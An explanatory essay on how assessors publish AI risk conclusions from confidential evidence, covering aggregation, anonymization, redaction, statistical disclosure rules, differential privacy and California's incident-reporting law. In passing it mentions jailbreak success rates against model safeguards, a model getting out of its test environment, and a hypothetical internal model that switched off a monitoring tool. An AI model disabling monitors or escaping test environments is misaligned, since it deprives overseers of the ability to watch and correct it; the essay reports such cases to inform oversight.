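# Publishing conclusions about AI risk from confidential evidence: aggregation, anonymization, bands, redaction and restricted annexes

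## Confidential evidence and published conclusions about AI risk

Confidential evidence is information that an assessor may use but may not publish in full. Much of what is known about the risks of advanced AI is confidential in this sense. The few companies that build the most capable models keep the evidence to themselves or show it to outside evaluators under certain conditions. The evaluators then have to publish accurate, useful conclusions without revealing anything they promised to withhold or should withhold.

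Suppose an assessor has tested the newest models of four developers, A, B, C and D. Specialists tried 200 times to get past each model's safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop it from helping with, for example, a chemical weapon. They succeeded in 4% of attempts against A's model, 5% against B's, 6% against C's and 41% against D's. All four companies gave access on condition that no result would appear under their names. The assessor could publish the average of 14%, which is correct but does not describe any of the four models. Naming D would break the agreement and might end the testing. Reporting only that safeguards vary between companies would respect the agreement but give readers almost no useful information.

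The figures are imaginary, but government testers are in much the same position. Britain's AI Security Institute had evaluated more than 30 models and shared results mainly within government and with AI companies before its *Frontier AI Trends Report* made some aggregated results public.

### The evidence and its holders

Test scores are the most familiar part of the evidence. Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, listed several ways of producing them: sets of questions, long sessions in which experts probe a model, studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker compared with a web search, and trials of models that act on their own. It also tests safeguards. In one early exercise, users broke a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompting, and more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. In another, accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from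 about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. The institute reported these results without naming the models, which it called only "LLMs" (large language models).

An outsider can repeat tests like these, at least roughly, on any model that is open to the public. Incident reports and internal use are harder to check. An incident report records something that went wrong, such as a model getting out of its test environment, and often only the company knows that it happened. Internal use means what a developer does with its own models, including unreleased ones. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell. Outsiders cannot test a model that the company has never shared, so for this evidence the public depends entirely on what the company discloses.

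Four kinds of organization publish conclusions from confidential evidence about AI risk: government institutes, international panels, regulators and AI developers. The British institute said in 2024 that it would publish a selection of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security information. California's regulators are to publish pooled figures on the incidents that companies report to them. Developers publish very unevenly. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model for 31 of them, and only nine of those results were available by launch. The companies may have tested the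 others privately, but outsiders cannot distinguish an untested model from one whose results were withheld.

Institutes mostly depend on developers to grant them access voluntarily. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation guarantees the British institute neither access to new models before release nor disclosure of incidents. Two months earlier, Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) had reported that Anthropic, a leading American developer, declined to submit its latest model to the institute. Whatever Anthropic's reasons, a company that can refuse access is well placed to negotiate what an evaluator may publish.

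### What two international assessments make of unpublished evidence

The UN General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members released their first findings on 1 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects a comprehensive report from them in 2027. According to the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026), developers of the most advanced systems "retain proprietary visibility" of what they have built, and companies largely design the methods used to evaluate them. Beyond the disclosures required by law, "government experts primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent third parties assess, and concludes that assurance of AI safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

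When developers can choose whether to take part, the contributor set, meaning the developers or models whose data go into a pooled figure, is partly self-selected. If D expects to do badly and stays away, the assessor has honest data from three careful companies, and no way of presenting those data can make up for D's missing results.

The panel's statement is a judgement about the state of affairs and comes with no count of what companies withheld. Its sentence about goodwill cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the panel. The two documents therefore agree partly because one relies on the other. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* criticizes the panel for warning about assessments that developers run on themselves while basing its own claims about AI capabilities heavily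 on evidence from developers and organizations close to them. The criticism is fair, but it also tends to confirm the panel's point, because a body without its own access has little other evidence to use.

Bengio and colleagues leave out unpublished evidence and say that it is missing. Their report draws on material published before December 2025 and discusses "information asymmetries". Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose during development and how their models did on internal tests, but much of this is never made public. The report accepts that companies can have legitimate reasons for withholding information about training data, such as protecting intellectual property and model security. It adds that secrecy can also hide bad practice, such as training on unlicensed material. It also says that policymakers have limited access to information on how developers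 test and monitor emerging risks.

Relying on published work lets readers look up the source behind a claim, but it limits the report to what companies have disclosed about frontier AI. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among the industry reviewers of the draft, so people who knew of unpublished results could in principle have objected to a sentence those results contradicted, though readers cannot tell whether anyone did.

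Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, proposed an industry advisory council for the UN panel that would meet at least three times a year. They reasoned that industry professionals have "unparalleled information" on capabilities and risks and may share more of it in regular meetings. But the panel may also promise to keep what it hears confidential, which would put it in the same position as the assessor with the four test results.

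### Three reasons for withholding

An assessor may have to withhold evidence because it is a trade secret, because it is a hazardous detail, or because of a promise to the source. Each reason calls for different handling.

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is kept secret. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are a clear example because a rival who had them would have the model. The secret must be kept from competitors, and sometimes the assessor doesn't need to see it either. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a "double-blind" evaluation that runs inside a sealed computing environment. The evaluator cannot see the weights of Google's Gemini model, Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts, and cryptographic checks confirm both. A score from such a test can be published without exposing the weights, but the arrangement does not settle who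 decides whether to publish it.

It also does little when the secret is part of the finding. Suppose D's model failed because of the way D built its filter. The public would most like to have that explanation, but D may regard it as proprietary engineering. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies count as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk, and that the overlap leads to arguments and redactions (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026). A company may also be tempted to call a bad score a trade secret. An assessor should be slow to accept that claim, because a 41% failure rate is embarrassing but a competitor cannot build anything with it.

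A hazardous detail is information that would help someone cause serious harm. In the example, it is the exact wording that got past D's safeguards. Neither D's permission nor removing D's name would make that wording safer to publish, since anyone could try it on all four models. Yet D needs to see it in full to repair the fault. It therefore makes sense to share different details with different audiences. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide for an international network of government evaluators, distinguishes the public, trusted actors such as governments, and the developers, who may need the vulnerabilities in detail. Where a test uses questions and answers about making weapons, the guide recommends that evaluators withhold the questions but publish how they created and checked the set, with enough description, and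 possibly some made-up examples, for readers to judge the result. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) had already made a similar proposal for evidence that a system can write malware or find exploitable flaws, which developers would report to governments, other developers and independent experts.

A promise of confidentiality to a source can cover information that is neither valuable to rivals nor dangerous. Suppose D tells the assessor in confidence that one of D's internal models switched off a monitoring tool in March. Publishing this would not help a competitor or a criminal, so only the promise prevents it. D can release the assessor from the promise, agree on a wording, or accept a date after which the promise lapses. If the assessor broke the promise, the public would learn about this one incident, but D and the other three might never disclose anything to the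 assessor again.

The terms of the promise therefore deserve as much attention as the tests, and they should be settled before anyone sees a result. Once D knows that its figure is 41%, it has a strong incentive to read the agreement narrowly. The companies also understand that the terms matter. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon spoke of "editorial independence". Reuters then reported, from two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. They worried that evaluators working inside one company might carry its secrets to another. One measure under discussion would bar evaluators from being embedded at one company while working at another. That is a reasonable guard against leaks,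 but it would also make it harder for any one person to compare D's result with those of A, B and C, and the result is hard to interpret without that comparison.

Evaluators also have reason to keep their tests secret. If the questions leak, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and later scores then mean little. For this reason, the Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada guide advises holding back a large share of any test set. Outsiders then cannot fully repeat the test, so they have to take even more on trust.

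### Five techniques and three tests

Disclosure control is any change to a publication meant to stop readers learning protected information from it. Assessors have five main techniques, and the four-developer case shows what each would put in front of a reader:

- Aggregation means publishing one figure computed from several developers' data, here the 14% average.
- Anonymization means publishing a finding without the name of the developer or model it concerns: "against one company's model, 41% of attempts succeeded".
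- A threshold verdict states that a result is above or below a set line without giving the result ("D exceeded 10%"), and a band gives a range such as 25–50% in place of the exact figure.
- Redaction removes marked passages, perhaps the page on how D's filter works, from a document that the assessor otherwise publishes.
- A restricted annex is a separate part of the report that goes only to named recipients, and it could carry all four names and scores.

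The test for any of these changes is whether the conclusion remains true and informative. The 14% average is true, but it makes A, B and C look two or three times worse than they are, and D about three times better. By contrast, saying that three companies were under 10% loses almost nothing that the data could support, because with 200 attempts per model, the differences between 4%, 5% and 6% are well within chance.

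D is a laggard, meaning a developer whose safety performance is well below that of the others. Publishing only the average hides this from D's customers and puts no pressure on D to improve. Anonymization does somewhat better because the public at least learns that a laggard exists, but suspicion then falls on A, B and C as well.

Finally, a determined reader, such as a rival or a journalist with time, outside knowledge and a motive, could still work out who an unnamed developer or model is. This is called re-identification, and it would be easy here. If the four models are on public sale, a reasonably skilled person could make 20 attempts on each and expect about eight successes against D's model and about one against each of the others, so leaving out the name would protect D for perhaps an afternoon. It would protect D much better if the finding concerned an internal model that no outsider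 can try, but the public also has the least chance of finding out about such a model for itself.

The three tests can conflict. "Three of the four models let through fewer than 10% of attempts, and one let through more than 40%" is true and informative, but because it is informative, a rival can learn from it exactly what to look for. An assessor could print that sentence and put D's name in a restricted annex for the government. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on what the government can do with the name. In Britain, the institute that tests the models is not a regulator, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment as a gap in the country's framework.

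## Pooled totals and what they reveal about single developers

The 14% average for the four imaginary models doesn't identify any developer, but developer C can use it to learn about the others. C knows that four companies took part and that its own figure was 6%. The four figures must total 56 (4 × 14), so those of A, B and D total 50. None of these three can be above 50%, and at least one must be about 17% or worse, as D's was, at 41%.

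Statistical offices have dealt with this problem for decades, because they publish totals for industries in which everyone knows the few large firms. Their rules are mostly arithmetic and carry over to AI developers almost unchanged, but the small number of developers makes them harder to apply. An office that finds a district's figure could reveal a firm's data can often merge that district with the next, but an assessor who has already pooled every frontier developer has no more to add. Although statistical offices have more data to combine, de Wolf and Schulte Nordholt (2022), of Statistics Netherlands, still warn that publishing about small groups raises problems of both accuracy and disclosure.

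### What counts as disclosure

The usual US definitions of disclosure come from the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Statistical Policy Working Paper 22*, a guide for government agencies that distinguishes three kinds. Identity disclosure happens when a reader can tell from the publication who a respondent is. Attribute disclosure happens when a reader learns confidential information and can attribute it to a particular respondent. Inferential disclosure happens when the publication lets a reader estimate a respondent's characteristics more accurately than they otherwise could.

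Agencies that publish tables worry mainly about attribute disclosure, which happens when a table reveals something confidential about a firm. The committee's primer, *Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methods*, explains that knowing a firm contributed to a table usually does no harm unless it leads to confidential information about the firm. If the law obliges every developer to report incidents, nobody learns much from the fact that a particular developer did. The primer also counts it as attribute disclosure if a rival can closely estimate a firm's business, even without the exact number.

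Some agencies do not try to prevent inferential disclosure. For example, if a report showed that incidents rise with the computing power a developer uses internally, a reader who knew one company's computing power could guess how many incidents it had. The committee gives two reasons for tolerating such guesses: statistics exist so that people can draw inferences from them, and patterns in a group often predict its individual members poorly. The second reason is much weaker for AI, because a pattern computed from four companies may mostly describe the largest one.

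### Testing a single total

Suppose four other imaginary developers, J, K, L and M, report 70, 20, 6 and 4 incidents to a regulator, which publishes the total of 100. Although the total is large, it covers only four developers, and they are the ones the regulator has to protect. Statisticians would therefore treat the total as magnitude data, a sum of quantities from several respondents, and apply stricter tests than they would to a count of respondents.

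Those tests appear in the chapter *Magnitude tabular data* of the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* by Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2025), a manual co-financed by the European Union and hosted online by the sdcTools project. In the chapter's notation, X is the total and x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on are the contributions from largest to smallest. Here X = 100, x₁ = 70 and x₂ = 20.

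Under the minimum-contributor rule, a total is unsafe if it has fewer than a set number of contributors, usually three. With one contributor, the total is that firm's figure. With two, each can subtract its own figure and get the other's exactly. The regulator's total has four contributors, so it passes.

An office can set n higher if it expects several contributors to pool what they know, or if one outsider knows several of their figures. The handbook's example is a financial adviser who works for three of the four firms in a total. Similarly, a law firm or testing company with K, L and M as clients could work out J's figure of 70. However, sdcTools advises against going much beyond three as a general rule, because an office rarely knows how many figures an outsider has. In an extreme case, 99 of 100 contributors are listed companies that publish their figures, and anyone can calculate the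 last one. The same would happen to J if K, L and M all announced their incident counts, even if the regulator had made no mistakes in handling the data.

The dominance rule deals with totals that consist mostly of one or two firms' data. A total is unsafe if the n largest contributions make up more than k per cent of it:

x₁ + … + xₙ > (k/100) · X

With n = 1 and k = 75, the total of 100 passes because J contributes only 70% of it. But this version of the rule doesn't prevent K from subtracting its own 20 and learning that J reported at most 80, about 14% above the true figure. sdcTools gives a worse case, a total of 100,000 in which the two largest firms contribute 50,000 and 49,000. The total easily passes a 90% test for the largest firm, yet the second firm can subtract its own contribution and estimate the largest to within 2%.

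The p% rule tests for this subtraction directly. The second-largest contributor's best upper estimate of the largest is X − x₂, which is too high by X − x₂ − x₁, the sum of everyone else's contributions. The total is unsafe if this margin is less than p per cent of the largest contribution:

X − x₂ − x₁ < (p/100) · x₁

For the regulator's total, the left side is 100 − 20 − 70 = 10. With p = 20, the right side is 14, so the total is unsafe to publish. With p = 10, the right side is 7, so the regulator could publish it. The choice of p depends on how much harm a close estimate would do.

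A dominance rule with n = 2 also accounts for K's knowledge, and the total fails it at k = 80 because J and K together make up 90% of the total. But sdcTools recommends the p% rule, which compares the error with the figure that needs protecting. The two-firm dominance rule compares the error with the whole total, so it tends to withhold figures that are safe enough to publish.

Of the four, K can estimate a rival's figure most closely. L can only say that J has at most 94, M can only say at most 96, and an outsider can only say at most 100. J can only say that K has at most 30, when the true figure is 20. A published total therefore protects the firm with the largest share least. J may have the worst safety record, or it may just have the most users or the most honest reporting, and K cannot tell which from the number.

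### Outside knowledge and permission

K may also have some idea of what L and M reported, because competitors in a small field read each other's safety documents, hire each other's staff and notice each other's outages. Suppose K can guess the combined figure for L and M, which is really 10, to within 50%, so between 5 and 15. J must then have reported between 65 and 75. K now knows J's figure to within about 7%, so a total that was safe at p = 10 is no longer safe. Under the handbook's extended rule for this case, a total is unsafe if the smaller contributions add up to less than p/q times the largest, where q is the percentage error in the intruder's guess. With p = 10 and q = 50, that limit is 14, and the combined figure of 10 for L and M is below it.

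sdcTools also insists that an office keep the values of p or k secret, and the example shows why. Suppose the regulator announces that it uses p = 10 and then publishes the total of 100. K now knows that the total passed, so the margin must be at least a tenth of J's figure. J's figure plus a tenth of it can be at most 80, which puts J at no more than about 72.7. By explaining its test, the regulator has cut K's error from 14% to 4%. An AI assessor can safely tell readers that it checks for dominant contributors, but it should leave out the number. This is an awkward rule for anyone who wants the whole method in the open.

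A company can also agree to let rivals estimate its figure, which is called a waiver. If J signs one, the regulator only has to protect the others. The largest figure still needing protection is K's 20, and J is now the rival best placed to estimate it. The margin is still 10, which is more than 20% of K's figure (4), so the total passes at p = 20 and can be published. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology describes such an arrangement in American farm statistics, where every party at risk must agree, can revoke its consent, and renews the agreement every five years. J may refuse, especially if its 70 would look bad.

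European foreign trade statistics give special protection only to firms that have asked for it. According to sdcTools, the standard rules would have forced statistical offices to withhold a very large part of the detailed trade tables, and the looser practice drew no serious complaints for a long time. An AI assessor negotiating its own terms could try the same default, provided the developers agree to it before they hand over any data.

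### Differencing and the second suppression

A total that passes every test on its own can still reveal one company's figure when combined with another total. Suppose one publication reports 100 incidents for all four developers and another reports 96 for the same period without M. Subtracting the second total from the first gives M's exact count, 4. Statisticians call this differencing. A regulator that applied only the minimum-contributor rule to each total would have approved both, because each has at least three contributors.

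This can happen even if nobody publishes a total "without M". For example, one table might cover all developers and another only the large ones, when M is the only small developer. Two regulators might publish figures for slightly different groups. A change in who contributes from one year to the next creates a similar risk and also distorts the trend. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology raises the same concern about online systems that let users request their own tables, because a user may piece together confidential data from a series of requests that the system checks only one at a time. An official who answers questions from legislators and journalists over several months could also reveal confidential data by checking each answer only on its own. Each new figure therefore needs checking against everything already published.

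When a table includes row and column totals, readers can sometimes work out a withheld figure by subtraction. In an example from sdcTools, an industry's production is 56,600 million euros, and two of its three subsectors account for 47,600 million and 8,002 million. The statistical office has withheld the third figure, but anyone can calculate that it is 998 million. To protect it, the office also has to withhold either the industry total or a second subsector's figure, even though that second figure was harmless on its own.

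When a table gives totals for both rows and columns, withholding two cells may not be enough. The table below uses numbers from another of the handbook's examples, with invented labels. Suppose the regulator needs to protect the number of loss-of-control incidents during internal use because only one developer had any.

| | Internal use | Released models | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Loss of control | withheld | withheld | 7 |
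| Risk of injury | withheld | withheld | 3 |
| Other | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 9 | 7 | 16 |

If the regulator withheld only the top left cell, readers could calculate it by subtracting its neighbour from 7. If it withheld the neighbour as well, they could subtract the other figures in the internal-use column from that column's total. To protect this one figure from exact subtraction, the regulator must withhold four of the six inner cells, arranged in a rectangle. Even then, readers can work out from the column that the first two kinds of internal-use incident add up to 6. No more than 3 of those can be in the second row, so the protected number must be between 3 and 6.

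How wide that range needs to be depends on the contributions behind the cell. If the regulator withheld the total of 100 for J, K, L and M from a larger table, and used p = 20, the highest total consistent with the rest of the table would have to be at least 104. K could then subtract its own 20, but could not put J's upper limit below 84, which is 20% above J's true 70. The handbook gives the general formula for this extra room above the true total as (p/100) · x₁ − (X − x₁ − x₂), which here is 14 − 10 = 4.

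Statistical offices accept such gaps in the details partly to preserve the totals for whole industries, which are usually safe to publish because they combine data from many firms. In an incident report on frontier AI, even the grand total can reveal information about a single developer because so few contribute. Combining incident types or adding two years together would make the table coarser without adding contributors.

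### Random noise and differential privacy

An assessor could instead add a random number to the total before publishing it. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for how much randomness is enough. In *Statistical Disclosure Control and Developments in Formal Privacy*, Shlomo describes it as part of a wider move from traditional disclosure rules to formal definitions of privacy. In another article, Shlomo explores how it could supplement the methods of statistical agencies.

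The standard compares two data sets that differ only in whether they include one contributor. A publishing method meets it if no result, or set of results, is more than e^ε times as likely with one data set as with the other. ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7, so whatever the regulator publishes, readers get only limited evidence about whether J is in the data or what J reported. Unlike the p% rule, this protection holds regardless of what K already knows, and the regulator can publish its settings without weakening the protection.

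The usual way to meet the standard for a total is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. The scale of the noise is the most that one contributor could change the total, divided by ε. If one developer could report up to 100 incidents, then at ε = 1 the scale is 100, as large as the true total. The published figure would be off by more than 69 about half the time, and it would be negative nearly one time in five.

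If 10,000 firms reported 25 incidents each, the total would be 250,000, and an error of 100 from the same noise would hardly matter. The size of the noise depends on how much one firm could contribute, not on how many firms there are. So the method still protects J when there are only four developers, but the noise makes the total useless.

The two obvious fixes don't help much. Raising ε to 20 would cut the scale to 5 and give a fairly accurate total, but the limit on the ratio of likelihoods would then be about 485 million, which gives no real protection. The regulator could instead cap each developer's contribution at 10 and use noise with a scale of 10. The capped figures for J, K, L and M would be 10, 10, 6 and 4, for a total of 30 before noise, but this would leave out most of J's incidents, which the public would most want to know about.

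A weaker promise would require less noise. If the regulator tried to hide only whether any one incident is in the data, each incident could change the total by 1, so noise with a scale of 1 would be enough and readers would see a figure close to 100. This could protect an individual report, but K could still estimate J's count almost as well as before.

### The former antitrust safe harbour

American antitrust authorities also had a test for pooled data, though they were less concerned about embarrassing a firm than about competitors using shared figures to coordinate prices. In 1996 policy statements on health care, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that, absent extraordinary circumstances, they would not challenge price or wage surveys that met certain conditions. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each statistic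 had to use data from at least five providers, none of which supplied more than 25% of it by weight. The figures also had to be aggregated enough that recipients could not identify any one provider's prices or pay.

These numbers are much stricter than a typical p% rule. If no firm has more than a quarter of the total, the firms outside the top two together hold at least half, which is at least twice the largest share. The second-largest firm's estimate of the largest firm's figure would then be at least 200% too high, compared with 14% for K. The imaginary incident total fails both tests because it has only four contributors and one of them accounts for 70% of the total.

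Antitrust agencies also used the test well beyond hospitals. WilmerHale's *To Share or Not to Share* (2023) reports that the FTC applied it generally in a 2014 public statement, and that the Justice Department cited it in guidance to other industries, including advice for human resources staff. On 3 February 2023 the Justice Department withdrew the statements, calling them outdated. Faegre Drinker's *FTC Joins DOJ and Withdraws Policy Statements Governing Information Exchanges* (2023) reports that the FTC did the same on 14 July and said it would judge exchanges case by case on general antitrust principles.

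Doha Mekki, a senior Justice Department official, had explained the reasoning in a speech the day before the department's announcement. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *DOJ Signals Heightened Scrutiny on Information Exchanges*, she said that having five or more participants does not guarantee that an exchange is harmless, especially if together they hold a large share of the market. She also said that new algorithms and AI have made data older than three months more valuable to competitors for some products, and that using a third party may even make the anticompetitive effects worse. The point about market share is especially relevant to frontier AI, because a survey of its leading developers would almost by definition cover much of the market.

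Withdrawing the safe harbour did not in itself make pooling illegal, but it took away an assurance companies and their lawyers had relied on. The antitrust risk is also real. American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* cites the Justice Department's settlement with Agri Stats, a firm that collected and distributed data from meat processors, over allegations that its reports had helped the processors raise prices and cut output. Incident counts are far less useful for fixing prices, but a survey of each developer's spending on safety testing could help all of them spend less.

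The US antitrust rules on sharing information between competitors remain unsettled. According to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 they opened an inquiry into possible new guidelines, without publishing a draft, and the Justice Department asked for comments on information and data sharing, among other topics. An AI company that doesn't want to join a voluntary pool can therefore point to real legal uncertainty, whether or not that is its main reason. A regulator that collects reports under a statute is in a stronger position, because the companies are obeying the law rather than arranging an exchange among themselves.

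### California's yearly incident report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act creates a pool of this kind. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and the public can report incidents too. Paul Hastings' *California Enacts New AI Safety and Transparency Laws* describes these incidents as model behaviour that causes, or materially risks, death, serious injury or loss of control over the model. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

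Starting on 1 January 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed since the previous report. The law, as published by Counsel Stack, requires the office to leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or US national security, and anything else that federal or state law prohibits it from including. Separate rules in the law cover what developers may redact from their own documents. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of agency reports, has a space for a link to each year's edition.

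The law exempts the reports behind the totals from California's Public Records Act, so readers will not be able to request them. The office and the Attorney General may pass individual reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Everyone else may be able to learn what companies have filed only from the yearly report.

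The section sets no minimum number of contributors and no limit on any one developer's share, so the office has to decide what "anonymized and aggregated" means in practice. If it received the 70, 20, 6 and 4 in the example, it could publish the total of 100 under the minimum-contributor rule but not under the p% rule with p = 20. The minimum-contributor rule is looser and seems the better choice for the grand total. Official statisticians use concentration rules for figures such as turnover, which a competitor can exploit commercially. A count of safety incidents, like a bad test score, is of little use to a competitor, so it is hardly a trade secret. However, a developer that expects rivals to work out its count may become slower to classify an event as critical. sdcTools similarly warns that businesses may refuse to answer the next survey, or answer inaccurately, if they see that a rival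 can uncover their figures.

The office should also state how many developers contributed. Readers need that number to judge whether 100 incidents come from across the industry or mostly from one company. With four contributors, publishing it adds little risk because K does not need it for its subtraction.

Breakdowns need much more caution than the grand total. The reporting form must record whether an incident involved internal use, so the office will have the data for a table like the one above. But some cells may contain a single developer, and rivals or journalists may already know which one. The office can avoid having to suppress cells in a finer table by planning from the start to publish only the grand total and a few broad categories. It also has to check the report against incidents that companies have disclosed themselves, because readers can subtract those from the published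 figures.

The report covers incidents that the office has reviewed, so a backlog can move incidents from one year's total into the next. The office may also designate federal rules that are at least as strict as California's, and developers can then choose to comply with those instead, even if the federal rules don't require them to report to the state. If J did this, its incidents might disappear from California's total, reducing it from 100 to 30. Anyone who knew that J had switched, and that the other developers' figures had changed little, could estimate J's earlier figure.

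The yearly report also leaves out a large part of what the state will hold, because the duty to publish pooled information covers only incidents. Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* provides a confidential portal for both these summaries and incident reports.

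### The parallel report on employees

Under a similar duty, the Attorney General must produce a yearly "anonymized and aggregated" report on the warnings from company employees that the office has reviewed. An earlier version of the bill, described in an analysis for the California Assembly, would have had the Attorney General publish one pooled summary of both incidents and whistleblower reports, but the final law splits the task. The text in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.14* (2025) repeats the list of information to leave out and adds anything that would compromise the employee's confidentiality. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives the same first due date, 1 January 2027, and names the Governor and Legislature as recipients.

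The total number of reports to the Attorney General will probably leave out many warnings. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that employees can also go to federal authorities, to people with authority over employees at their company or to authorized investigators, and that employers must offer an anonymous internal channel. A total of three reports could therefore mean that employees had few concerns or that most of them reported their concerns elsewhere.

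With employee reports, identity disclosure is itself the harm. An engineer at J who has gone to the Attorney General may want nobody at the company to know, whereas it is no secret that J files incident reports, since the law requires them. The employer also knows more than most readers. If J has recently heard an internal complaint about a disabled monitoring tool, and the yearly report mentions one employee report on that subject, J's managers may quickly guess who sent it.

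The minimum-contributor rule can fail in two ways in such a report. Ten employees of one company count as ten contributors if the aim is to protect the employees, but as only one if the aim is to protect the company. Two reports from two companies may be too few to protect either the companies or the employees. The Attorney General has to apply the rule once for employees and once for developers, and publish a category only if it passes both times. If there are only three reports in a year, this could leave only the total to publish.

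## Trends in pooled figures when the contributors change

When an assessor publishes a pooled figure every year, the figure can change because developers join or leave between reports, even if no developer's own figure changes. This is called a composition effect. It can hide a decline at every developer that stays, or make a general improvement look like a decline.

Suppose an assessor measures how many hours an expert needs to defeat the safeguards on each developer's best model, so a higher figure is better. In year one, three developers, P, Q and R, score 10, 8 and 6, and the assessor publishes the mean, 8. In year two, P falls to 9, Q falls to 7 and R no longer takes part. The mean of 9 and 7 is still 8, so the published trend is flat even though safeguards got worse at both remaining developers.

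P and Q, the stayers, averaged 9 in year one and 8 in year two, which contributes −1 to the change in the mean. Leaving R's 6 out of the year-one figures would have raised their mean from 8 to 9, so R's exit contributes +1, and the two cancel out. The same arithmetic works for any number of stayers, leavers and newcomers:

change in the mean = (S₂ − S₁) + x(S₁ − X) + e(E − S₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the stayers' means in years one and two. X is the leavers' mean in year one, and x is their share of that year's contributors, here one third. E is the newcomers' mean in year two, and e is their share of that year's contributors.

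Now suppose instead that P, Q and R each gain an hour in year two, reaching 11, 9 and 7, but a newcomer, T, joins with a model that an expert can break in one hour. The mean drops from 8 to 7. The stayers contribute +1 to the change and T contributes −2, which is a quarter of the gap between T's score of 1 and the stayers' new mean of 9. It would be wrong to report that developers' safeguards had weakened, because they improved at every developer with scores for both years.

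Economists use such splits to study whole industries. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, divide changes in productivity among surviving, entering and exiting firms, and argue that other methods misstate the effects of entry and exit. They found that such errors accounted for up to 10 percentage points of productivity growth in Slovenian manufacturing between 1995 and 2000. The same kind of error would arise in the example if the assessor compared T with the year-one mean of 8. T would then account for −1.75 and the stayers for only +0.75, although each stayer gained a full hour.

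A composition effect can still reflect a real change in the world. If T's model has just gone on sale, attackers have an easier target than before, and the lower mean partly reflects that. If the model had been on sale for years and T has only now agreed to testing, nothing has changed for attackers. R may have shut down, or it may still be selling a model that nobody outside the company tests any more. Readers need to know which of these happened, and they can't learn that from the mean.

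### Simpson's paradox and sampling error

Simpson's paradox can occur even if no developer joins or leaves. A trend that holds within every group reverses in the combined data, usually because the groups' relative sizes have changed. Suppose that in year one testers attack P's model 300 times and succeed 10% of the time, and attack Q's model 100 times and succeed 40% of the time. The combined success rate is 17.5%. In year two the rates fall to 8% for P and 36% for Q, but the testers make 100 attempts on P's model and 300 on Q's, so the combined rate rises to 29%. The assessor can fix this by giving each developer equal weight in both years, which makes the combined rate fall from 25% to 22%. Equal weighting doesn't correct for R's exit, because R has no year-two figure.

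Sampling error comes from measuring only a limited number of tasks or attempts. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) usually has each model try each task 10 times and calculates a success rate for each task. It then divides the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of tasks to get a standard error. More tasks would generally reduce this error, but even perfect measurements of P, Q and R would leave the mean at 8 in both years. P's fall from 10 hours to 9 could be luck, if the expert happened to try the right attack a little sooner. Error bars help the assessor rule out luck but not a change in contributors, and the assessor has to rule out both before announcing a trend.

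### When British banks left the European figures

The European Banking Authority (EBA) publishes a quarterly dashboard of risks in the banking sector. After the United Kingdom left the EU in January 2020, the EBA removed British banks from its European average, starting with the March figures, but kept their subsidiaries in EU countries. British banks had held about a fifth of all the loans in the sample, and the pandemic reached Europe in the same quarter that they were removed.

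The authority also recalculated the December figures without British banks, so that it could compare the same group in both quarters:

| Indicator | December 2019, as published | December 2019, without British banks | March 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad loans as a share of all loans | 2.7% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Loans relative to deposits | 114.9% | 121.9% | 121.4% |
| Assets pledged as collateral | 27.3% | 25.0% | 26.7% |
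| Liquid assets relative to expected outflows | 149.9% | 148.2% | 148.9% |
| Return on equity | 5.7% | 5.9% | 1.3% |

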